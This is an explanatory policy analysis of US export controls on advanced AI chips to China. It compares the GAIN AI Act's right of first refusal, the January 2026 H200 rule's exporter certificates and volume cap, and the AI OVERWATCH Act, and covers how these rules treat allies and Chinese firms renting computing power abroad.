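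The White House agreed with Nvidia. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (26 September 2025) reports that David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure. The administration feared that the bill would interfere with plans to sell American chips around the world and conflict with its recent deals over sales to China. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Thomas Howell's CSIS article quoted him as evidence that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem.

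That part of the opposition's case has weakened, since Nvidia itself was describing a severe shortage a year later. Howell's other practical objection was that licensing paperwork could delay deliveries to American as well as foreign customers. No version of the bill requires an export licence for a sale inside the United States, so the paperwork would affect American buyers only indirectly, for example if chips sat in a warehouse during the notice period.

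Supporters and opponents also disagreed about the purpose of export controls. Howell and Reason called the bill protectionism. That is partly fair, because the right of first refusal depends on whether an American buyer wants a chip, not on what a Chinese buyer would do with it. Supporters such as Cass saw this as part of the bill's appeal.

### From Senate passage to removal

The text reached the Senate floor in the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had put it in his manager's amendment, a package of changes from the senator in charge of a bill. This early draft differed slightly from the version that Banks and Warren filed separately. According to Tom's Hardware, it also made sellers certify that foreign buyers would not use the chips to undercut American competitors outside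 their home market. A chip maker could hardly know that about its customers, and the clause does not appear in the separate amendment or in the later bills.

LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025) records that the Senate passed the defence bill, with the GAIN AI Act among its titles, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The margin is a poor measure of support for the chip provision because senators were voting on the whole year's defence policy, and the provision was in a package that Washington Technology wrongly describes as noncontroversial. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the vote a setback for the industry, which had tried to keep the measure out.

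Moolenaar's amendment to the House defence bill was almost identical to the Senate text, but the House passed its bill without any such provision. The two chambers had to agree on a single text, so the provision's supporters needed to win over House negotiators while the White House was asking for its removal. The separate bills of October and November proposed the idea again and fixed some of its faults. They also exempted trusted United States persons (American companies approved to run chips abroad) from some licences, which gave large cloud companies a reason to favour the legislation.

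In early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the final act would leave the measure out, and it did. Negotiators kept a provision restricting American investment in Chinese technology, which Warren welcomed, according to MeriTalk. Pressure from the White House and Nvidia most likely explains why they dropped the measure, though objections to its drafting gave undecided members a respectable reason to go along.

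On 4 December 2025, within a month of backing S. 3150, half its sponsors (Cotton, Coons and McCormick) joined three other senators in introducing the *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025*, which would forbid all licences to export advanced chips to foreign adversaries. These sponsors may have seen the right of first refusal as the most they could get in a defence bill. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and in January 2026 BIS adopted its own priority test.

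Congress has not revived the GAIN AI Act. The last recorded action on S. 3150 is its referral to the Senate Banking Committee on the day it was introduced, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Banks has moved on to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he got into the Senate's next defence bill in July 2026, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Two other chip bills were due to be added. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the House defence bill of December 2026 contains the same three bills, which do not include the GAIN AI Act.

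Banks's argument has changed along with the bill. In September 2025 he talked about American companies waiting for chips. On 7 December 2026, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported his call for the Senate to pass the new measure without delay. He cited a poll in which 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the best chips to China and 36% opposed them. A rule to serve Americans first is now a secondary part of his programme, and it would require a certificate from the Commerce Department rather than from the seller.

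## Supply certificates and volume caps: the H200 rule and the AI OVERWATCH Act

A *supply certificate* is a formal statement by someone other than American buyers that an export will not leave those buyers short. Under a right of first refusal, by contrast, the buyers protect themselves by claiming the chips. The January 2026 rule on the H200 requires the exporter to make this statement and adds a volume cap. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which was part of the defence bill before Congress on 9 December 2026, would require the government to make it and would also ban sales of stronger chips.

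### What the exporter must certify

To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet nine requirements that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out in the rule. Three of them protect American buyers:

1. The exporter will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times.
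2. The exports will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
3. The total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than half of the total shipped to American customers in the same model of chip.

The promise about delays covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia can't sell H200s to China if that makes an American Blackwell order late. The promise still applies after BIS grants the licence. Suppose Nvidia gets a licence for 50,000 H200s in March and has shipped 20,000 by June, when an American company orders 5,000. If Nvidia has only 30,000 left and can't make more in time, it must fill the American order first, which leaves 25,000 for China.

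The promise about factory capacity also covers other chipmakers' American customers. If the wafers for Nvidia's Chinese orders would otherwise have become AMD chips for an American cloud company, Nvidia's certificate would be false, though Nvidia might have no way of knowing. But the promise covers only "foundry capacity", meaning factories that make chips for other companies, such as TSMC's. Memory makers produce their own designs, so their factories probably don't count. Memory has been one of the scarcest inputs in 2026, but under this rule a memory shortage matters only if it makes an American order late.

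Chips already in a warehouse use no new factory capacity. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock shortly before the rule came out, so it could have sold many of them to China and still signed the second promise honestly. New production is harder to justify, because TSMC could use much of the same capacity to make Blackwells. Nvidia would have to show that the capacity for China was additional, or that no American user would have received the chips it could have made instead.

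Exporters can get case-by-case review before they sign the certificate, as long as they commit to submitting it before the chips are shipped. An exporter may therefore hold a licence before anyone has certified the supply. An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' speed, but no outside body checks the claims about orders and factories. BIS undertakes to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certificate by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

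BIS estimated that about 100 extra applications a year would take exporters 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes each. An exporter may be able to fill in the standard form in that time, but would need far longer to show that no American order will be late.

Most of the other requirements concern security in China. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers, and must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out computing power also needs BIS's approval to share a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) with users the application didn't name, if the model was trained on the chips. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, which Chinese developers often do. But American officials would struggle to prove which chips a model was trained on.

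### How many chips the cap allows

If American customers have received *U* chips of one model for use in the United States, the cap lets China receive at most *U*/2. China's share of the two markets combined is then at most *U*/2 divided by 3*U*/2, or one third. Sales to other countries don't affect the cap.

Nvidia doesn't publish the number of H200s it has shipped to American customers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) put the cap at nearly 900,000, which implies American shipments of nearly 1.8 million. The cap is probably rising slowly, because Americans now buy few H200s. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's whole Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion worldwide. Even if all of that revenue had come from Americans buying H200s at $25,000 each, they would have bought 80,000, which would have raised the cap by 40,000.

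The one-third share covers sales of only one ageing model, so it is less generous than it sounds. By Epoch AI's estimates, 900,000 H200s have less than 4% of the TPP of all the chips Nvidia is making in 2026.

The same formula would allow far more if it applied to a chip that Americans buy in large numbers. Suppose Americans had received 4 million B200s and BIS raised its performance limits to admit that chip. China could then buy 2 million B200s, which have as much TPP as 4.6 million H200s, or about five times what the cap allows now.

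The cap can be close to zero for a chip designed for China. The H20 is slow enough to qualify for case-by-case review, but China's allowance is half of what American customers have bought, so if they have bought none, the allowance is zero. The condition that a chip must already have been on sale in the United States appears only in BIS's summary, not in the amended regulations, so the cap is the main limit on exports to China of chips that have not been sold in the United States.

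BIS's introduction to the rule caps the number of chips, while the regulation itself caps their total TPP. The result is the same unless China gets a slower version of the chip, in which case two chips at half speed would count as one under the TPP cap. The exporter has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch, so BIS could refuse to treat the two versions as the same product.

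It is also unclear whose exports count toward the cap, because the regulation requires "the applicant" to show that exports to China stay within it but does not mention other exporters. If three companies exported H200s and each counted only its own, together they could send China one and a half times as many as Americans had received. The introduction refers to aggregate shipments of the product, which suggests that BIS counts all companies' exports together. That is the sensible reading, but each company would then need its competitors' figures to certify compliance, and BIS may be the only body that has them all.

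### How many H200s reached China

The table compares the number of chips at each stage with CNAS's estimate of the cap. The figures for requests and approvals include AMD chips, which have their own cap.

| Stage | Chips | Compared with a cap of 900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million | Almost four times |
| BIS approved, up to 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 98% |
| In Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | 67% |
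| Beijing might admit, according to one report | Fewer than 200,000 | Under 22% |
| Nvidia's recorded sales, May to October, at an assumed $25,000 each | Fewer than 135,000 | Under 15% |

BIS's approvals came close to the estimated cap, so the cap probably determined the total more than doubts about particular buyers did. This is uncertain because CNAS had to estimate American sales. It is also hard to tell whether the supply certificate held back any chips, since exporters could submit it after approval.

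After that, the main obstacle was Beijing, which restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to Reuters reporting in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even if each of the ten had received about 10,000 H200s, as several large internet companies had by November, the total would have been about 100,000, roughly a ninth of the cap.

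Nvidia's accounts also point to small sales. At $25,000 a chip, its revenue from H200s for China in the two quarters to October would have paid for fewer than 135,000 chips, less than a quarter of the 600,000 reported to be in Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of that stock as sold, or the estimate, which AsiaOne attributes to two unnamed people, may be too high.

Nvidia's forecast now leaves out all data-centre revenue from China, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at a Senate hearing on 3 December that China should have access to older generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure.

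Beijing objects to American restrictions even while it limits imports of the chips that Washington allows. When senators moved to put three export bills into the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The two positions can be reconciled because one of the bills, the MATCH Act, would cut off more of the foreign machines that Chinese factories need to make replacements for American chips.

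### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

Brian Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 December 2025, ten days after President Trump announced the H200 sales. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the GAIN AI Act's main Senate sponsors, introduced a Senate version of Mast's bill with four colleagues in 2026. Congressional negotiators then put a third version into the defence bill for fiscal 2027.

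The negotiated version would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for the next 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban would last at least 18 months and that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Neither article mentions a supply certificate. The House and Senate bills word their certificates differently, and the negotiators may have changed or dropped the certificate.

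The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* would divide data-centre chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every licence to send a "restricted" chip to a country of concern, or to a company that is based there or has its ultimate parent there. BIS could license a weaker "covered" chip, but only after certifying to Congress that the sale would do no harm.

The bill would restrict a chip if its TPP was 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS set in January. It would also restrict a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density (TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres) was 21 or more. The H200's density is about 19. A chip built from only one of the B200's two processors would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the main threshold, but a density of about 22, so the bill would ban it.

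That chip would be within both of the January rule's speed limits. The main obstacle would be the volume cap, because a new chip with no American sales has no allowance for China.

The Senate bill is stricter with chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026. It would restrict these at a TPP of 4,800, or at a lower TPP if they were dense enough. Since 2022 Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under American limits, and this clause would leave it much less room to do so. But none of the tests for a restricted chip measures memory speed, so Nvidia could still design a chip with low processing power and very fast memory, as it did with the H20, and apply for a licence to sell it.

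| Chip | January 2026 rule | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Case-by-case review, but a cap close to zero | Licence possible, with government certificates |
| Nvidia H200 | Case-by-case review, with an exporter's certificate and a cap | Licence possible, with government certificates |
| A new chip with one of the B200's processors | Within the speed limits, but no initial allowance | Banned |
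| Nvidia B200 and Rubin | Presumption of denial | Banned |

In practice, a presumption of denial and a ban both keep the B200 out of China, but officials can reverse a presumption of denial more easily. BIS can drop one without asking anyone outside the government, as it did for the H200. Under the Senate bill, BIS could change the technical limits only after two years, with a majority vote of an interagency committee and at least 30 days' consultation with Congress. The two years would start when the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China.

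Supporters of the ban on Blackwell chips think the chips are dangerous in China even if every American buyer has enough. The supply certificate for weaker chips such as the H200 is partly about whether Americans would go short, so it allows more sales when supply improves. McGuire's objection to priority rules is that a surplus chip does as much harm in China as a scarce one. That objection still applies to the H200, but not to Blackwells, which are banned regardless of supply.

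### What officials would have to certify

At least 30 days before approving a licence for a covered chip, the head of BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees. The submission would name the buyer, the quantity and the conditions of the licence. It would also include four certificates and the analysis behind them:

1. The government can verify and enforce that the buyer does not support its country's armed forces, intelligence services, surveillance or cyber operations.
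2. The sale will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the availability of chips and their main components, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for Americans.
3. The sale will not harm American technology leadership and the country's lead over the buyer's country in installed computing power.
4. The sale will not harm national security.

The House bill of 2025 had a much stricter supply certificate. Officials would have had to certify that there was enough HBM, and enough of the other main components, to meet "the entirety of the demand" of Americans. This test depends almost entirely on the state of the whole market rather than on the sale itself. In the conditions of 2026, it would have amounted to a ban, because officials could not have truthfully signed the certificate while any American demand for memory went unmet, even for H200s that had sat in a warehouse for a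 year.

Under the Senate bill, officials would judge the effect of the sale itself. If Nvidia sold 10,000 H200s from stock that no American buyer wanted, officials could reasonably certify that the sale did not harm supply. Making 10,000 new ones would use enough memory for about 4,900 Rubin chips. Officials would have to decide whether that was an adverse effect or too small to matter, and the bill sets no threshold.

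The certificate on installed computing power is even harder to interpret. Suppose data centres in the United States have as much computing power as 20 million H200s, and those in China have as much as 4 million. A sale of 900,000 H200s to China would reduce the American lead from 16 million to 15.1 million, and the ratio from 5 to about 4.1. Every sale to China shrinks the lead, so officials who read the certificate literally could never sign it. If it only requires the United States to stay well ahead, they could approve very large sales.

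How strictly the certificates were read would therefore depend a lot on who was in office. The 2025 administration thought there were plenty of chips and wanted to sell some to China, so it would probably have read both certificates loosely. An administration that opposed the sales could refuse nearly all of them under the same wording.

The lead would depend on where the chips are, because the bill refers to "nationally-installed" capacity. A data centre in Malaysia would count toward neither country's total, whether it belonged to an American cloud company or a Chinese company. A sale to a Chinese company's data centre there would therefore be easier to certify than a sale to the same company in Shanghai. The January rule is stricter on Chinese companies' sites abroad than on those in China, with a presumption of denial for the sites abroad.

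The bill would make it harder for officials to hide weak reasoning, because they would have to send Congress the analysis behind each certificate. The Director of National Intelligence could add a separate assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. If the intelligence agencies thought BIS was underestimating the risk, the committees could hear about it before BIS issued the licence.

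Both original bills would also stop sales temporarily before any of these certificates came into use. They would cancel every existing licence to send covered chips to companies in or from countries of concern, and BIS would have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department delivered its strategy to Congress. Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy, so the department could end the ban quickly or keep it going for years, depending on when it delivered the strategy.

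If those clauses are in the final law, the licences for almost 880,000 chips will lapse, including any unused portions. The H200s in Hong Kong might not be affected. American law already treats them as being in China, so their approved buyers could probably move them to the mainland without a new licence, if Beijing let them in.

The strategy would have to include a finding on whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. David Sacks and Nvidia have made the main argument for selling, which is that sales keep China dependent. Officials who agreed would have to defend that view in writing, with figures for Chinese production in 2026 and 2027.

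### From the first bills to the defence bill

The House bill would have stopped all sales until the strategy was ready, then let BIS license any AI chip if officials could sign the certificates. The Senate sponsors added a permanent ban on stronger chips and softened the supply certificate. After these changes, much of the bill's effect depended on how powerful a chip was rather than on whether chips were scarce.

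The ban in the negotiated text seems weaker than the Senate's if it ends after 18 months. But "at least 18 months" could also mean how long officials must wait before they can start changing the technical limits, as in the House bill. The difference will matter a great deal to Chinese companies deciding whether to wait for Blackwells or buy from Huawei.

Congress's role has also changed between versions. The House bill set up a fast procedure for a joint resolution to block a licence during the 30-day wait. The Senate bill dropped that procedure and only required notice to the committees. Reports of the negotiated text suggest that it restores the power to block sales.

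Congress's power to block a sale is limited if it still works through a joint resolution, because the president can veto one. The president would have good reason to do so when administration officials had just approved the sale, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. The notice may matter more than the vote, because an administration might avoid a sale that it would have to defend in public. Under the January rule, by contrast, Mast published the licence records six months after the last approvals they cover.

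The bill moved through Congress faster than the GAIN AI Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill. Lawmakers then became more interested in chip exports after the scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation that China denies. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other export bills in the defence legislation. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed.

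At the hearing that day, Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. Nvidia has less to lose from the new bill than from the GAIN AI Act. It already can't sell Blackwells to China, it has stopped shipping H200s there, and the bill would not require it to offer those chips to Americans first. Warren described the aim of the export bills partly as "Don't send chips to China", which goes further than the new bill, since BIS could still license the H200.

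Negotiators released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. According to Techkoll, it was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, and then before both chambers for a final vote. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. As of 9 December, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not yet law and still needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The act's chances were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

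### How the certificates compare with a right of first refusal

| | GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The seller | The exporter | The head of BIS, with other agencies |
| Who receives the certificate | BIS | BIS | Two congressional committees |
| Main supply test | No American backlog, now or foreseeable within 12 months | No delay to American orders and no diverted factory capacity | No harm to American supply of chips and components |
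| Limit on quantity | None | Half of American shipments of the same chip | None |
| Public notice before the sale | At least 15 business days | None | None |
| Can Americans claim the chips? | Yes | Only by ordering them in the usual way | No |

The three tests can produce different results for the same sale. The seller in the earlier example wants to send 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company while an American hospital group is waiting for 64 late Blackwells. Under S. 3150, the late order is a backlog regardless of why it is late, and the whole sale has to wait.

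Under the January rule, the cause does matter. The exporter can sign if the H200s are already in stock, because selling them won't delay the hospital's Blackwells. It can't sign if it still has to make the H200s and they need packaging that it could use for the Blackwells. The January rule is the more precise of the two, but also the easier to get around, because only the exporter really knows what it would have made instead.

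Under the Senate bill, the hospital's 64 chips would probably not affect the decision. Officials would consider the supply of chips and memory across the country, and could decide that one late order made no difference.

The start-up that wants 200 of the H200s would do best under S. 3150. The seller would have to announce that the chips were available, and the start-up could then claim them. The January rule also puts the start-up ahead of China if it orders in time, but the exporter doesn't have to tell anyone about the pending sale, so the chips may be in Hong Kong before the start-up hears about it. The Senate bill does not give the start-up's order priority over China's.

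The start-up would also find it hard to challenge a certificate it thought was false. Neither the January rule nor the Senate bill sets up a procedure for buyers to object, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. The start-up could complain to BIS, or to a member of one of the two committees during the 30-day wait. But it would first have to learn about the application, and it might not want to accuse a company whose chips it needed.

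Each arrangement also relies on someone who lacks part of the information. A seller knows its own orders and stock but can't see its competitors' orders, so its certificate is good evidence about late deliveries but poor evidence about the supply of memory. BIS could see the shortage as a whole by collecting figures from Nvidia, AMD and the memory makers, but it would depend on those companies for the figures. It would also have to keep the figures current, because supply can change within months.

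Exporters and officials also face different risks when they sign a certificate. An exporter can be penalised for a false one, so its lawyers have a reason to be careful, while officials who sign a doubtful one mainly risk criticism at a hearing. This difference matters most when the administration favours the sale, as it did in January 2026, when it also arranged to collect a 25% tariff on the chips. A sensible law would have sellers certify their own orders and BIS certify the supply of memory and factory capacity, but none of the three requires both.

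## Where allies and third countries stand in the ranking

Neither the GAIN AI Act nor the January 2026 rule gives allied buyers a right to be served before Chinese buyers. Suppose a Japanese company and a licensed Chinese company each want 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia has only 10,000 left after filling its American orders. Nvidia may sell them to the Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the January rule's supply certificate and volume cap on customers in the United States, so a late delivery to the Japanese company doesn't count against the exporter.

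Allies usually come out ahead anyway, because selling to them is easier. Nvidia generally doesn't need a licence to send a Japanese company any of its chips. To sell to a Chinese company, it needs a licence and a laboratory test, and it has to pay a 25% tariff. A Chinese buyer can still get ahead of a Japanese one by offering enough to make up for these obstacles.

### Whether the GAIN AI Act put allies behind Americans

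Neither Senate text of the bill required chip makers to fill American orders before all foreign ones, although news coverage in September 2025 often said the bill did. In the September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, the right of first refusal applied only to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to "countries of concern". The amendment defined a country of concern as any country that the Director of National Intelligence believed was hosting, or intended to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. This could have included a friendly country that offered China a naval base.

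The priority test did not apply to other countries, but sales to many of them would still have needed a licence. The amendment exempted only Country Groups A:4, A:5 and A:6, which include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and most of Europe, but not Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. S. 3150, the November version, dropped the worldwide licence requirement.

The coverage was more accurate about how sellers might behave. Suppose a firm has 100 chips, and Americans want 90, allies 20 and China 10. With no rule, the firm might sell 75 to Americans, 15 to allies and 10 to China. If only Americans have priority, a firm that wants to keep its Chinese customer must first sell Americans all 90 chips they want. The last 10 then go to China, leaving none for allies. A firm willing to give up the Chinese sale could still send allies all 20. Allies therefore do worse under this kind of rule the more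 a seller values its business in China.

Congress could fix this by counting late orders from allied companies as part of the backlog. Neither Senate text does so.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration wrote the fullest ranking of countries so far. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries more than others. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

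| Group | Examples | What buyers there could get |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Japan, Germany, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Most other countries | Poland, India, Israel, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H200s per country from 2025 to 2027, plus special approvals |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

The national cap was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 H200s per buyer each year didn't count towards the cap. A company that met strict security standards could also apply for its own allowance, which rose to about 320,000 H200s in each country by the end of 2027.

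American cloud companies could get a single approval to build data centres around the world, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. A company with a million H200s could install up to 70,000 in Malaysia. To add another 7,000 there, it would have had to increase its worldwide total by 100,000.

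The Diffusion Rule ranked countries by how much they could receive. It was not a priority rule in the strict sense, because Nvidia could still serve a Polish buyer before a German one. The caps would also have applied when chips were plentiful, so a Polish company could have been refused chips even if no other buyer wanted them.

The middle group included many countries that considered themselves American allies, among them 17 of the 27 members of the European Union. The European Commission argued that letting the whole EU buy American chips without limits was in America's own interest. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would look elsewhere, which in practice meant China. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and complained that it had reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier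 status". The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American partners.

The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement, until the rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its control over foreign-made chips.

### Deals in place of caps

The Trump administration wanted to sell more chips abroad and negotiated country by country instead of setting national caps. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies would propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and security, and the government would support the ones it chose with financing and diplomacy. The order did not reserve any chips for these packages, so a foreign government that buys a package may still have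 to wait for Nvidia's chips.

The largest deals were in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports at the time said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. If each chip is counted as being as fast as a B300, each approval allowed more than two and a half times the computing power of the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for a whole country. Since the UAE left Country Group D:4 in July 2026, exporters apparently no longer need a licence for AI chips solely because the chips are going there.

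Officials considered another worldwide scheme. According to *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a draft from early 2026 would have tied licensing to the size of the planned data centre, with an easier route for shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s. It would also have required some foreign companies to invest in return for chips. The draft then disappeared from the government's list of pending rules, and an American official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage.

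### The exemption for trusted United States persons

S. 3150 would also favour allies and third countries by making it easier for American companies to run chips there. BIS could approve an American company as a *trusted United States person*, which would let it send chips abroad without applying for certain licences each time. The company would have to own and control the chips once they were running, and could not install them in a country of concern.

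BIS would set the detailed standards, but the bill lists five requirements:

- The company must have physical security and cybersecurity measures to stop chips from being diverted.
- It may not install a majority of its computing power, measured in TPP, outside the United States.
- No entity based mainly in a country of concern may hold more than 10% of the company.
- The company must give some preference to suppliers whose factories support the revival of American chipmaking.
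- It must pass an annual audit, or formally attest that it meets the security, location and ownership conditions.

Under the second requirement, a company must have at least as much computing power at home as abroad. Suppose it has 600,000 H200s in the United States and 400,000 elsewhere. It could add 200,000 abroad before it had to expand at home. The requirement is close to the Diffusion Rule's limit, but S. 3150 has no separate limit for each country, so the company could put all 600,000 of its foreign chips in the UAE. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company of that size could have put only 84,000 there.

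The exemption would help allies that are willing to rent computing power from Microsoft or Amazon, but not those that want to own their chips, as many of the governments now paying for national data centres do. A foreign government may also worry that an American company that owns the chips would follow Washington's orders in a dispute.

The November 2026 rule has made part of this proposal out of date. It exempts American-owned companies in the five newly restricted countries and doesn't require them to keep most of their computing power in the United States. The bill waives licences under two named sections of the export regulations, but BIS put its new requirements in two other sections, so Congress would have to update the bill's exemption to cover them.

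### When a data centre abroad serves Chinese customers

A ranking based on where chips go doesn't necessarily control who uses them. BIS decided in January 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Blackwell chips and rent them all to ByteDance, although ByteDance could not have bought them for its own data center in Malaysia.

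Priority rules have the same gap. In that example, ByteDance would get computing power on the same terms as a Malaysian bank. Nvidia's customer is Malaysian, so S. 3150 would not require a notice to American buyers, and the January rule would not count the chips towards China's cap.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two thirds of the overseas demand is for data centres in South-East Asia.

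The November rule deals with this by controlling the chips rather than the rental contract. Its threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance) supplied to companies from China and the other restricted countries. That equals only 200 B300s or 86 Rubins, so two of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin systems would exceed it. Garcia Herrero says the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres together. They also can't evade the rule by buying chips for one purpose and then switching to another. If an Australian operator installs chips for local hospitals and later rents them to Alibaba, it needs a licence at that point. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for social media users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same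 threat.

The new restrictions on AI chip sales depend on who the customer is, so they also reach data centres in allied countries, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them as covering data centres in embargoed countries. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be affected.

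Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy Rubin chips next year, but less so for one that already has all the chips it needs.

BIS will review applications for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad case by case, even for Blackwells, while a Chinese company that wants to own Blackwells abroad faces a presumption of denial. BIS's outline of the new licence doesn't include a supply certificate or a cap. A Chinese company could therefore get permission to rent chips in Malaysia while American buyers were still waiting for the same model.

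### What happened after the rule came out

The first effects appeared within days. Rental prices for the B300 fell, and operators in Asia began looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The chief executive of Liquid Compute told Bloomberg that they were "trying to broker it into the US". If they succeed, Americans will get computing power that Chinese companies would otherwise have used. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act would then have the result they wanted without a right of first refusal. Start-ups could benefit most, since they are more likely to rent computing power than to buy chips.

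Nvidia has told its partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, as Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December. If the suspension lasts, buyers elsewhere, including those in allied countries, should get more of Nvidia's output. Southeast Asian companies will have to wait, even if they have no Chinese customers.

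Banks have become more cautious too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. No deal had been reported cancelled. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The two figures measure different things and may overlap.

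Some operators depend heavily on one Chinese customer. The Singaporean company DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. In October, DayOne raised about $3.67 billion more to expand in the Malaysian state of Johor.

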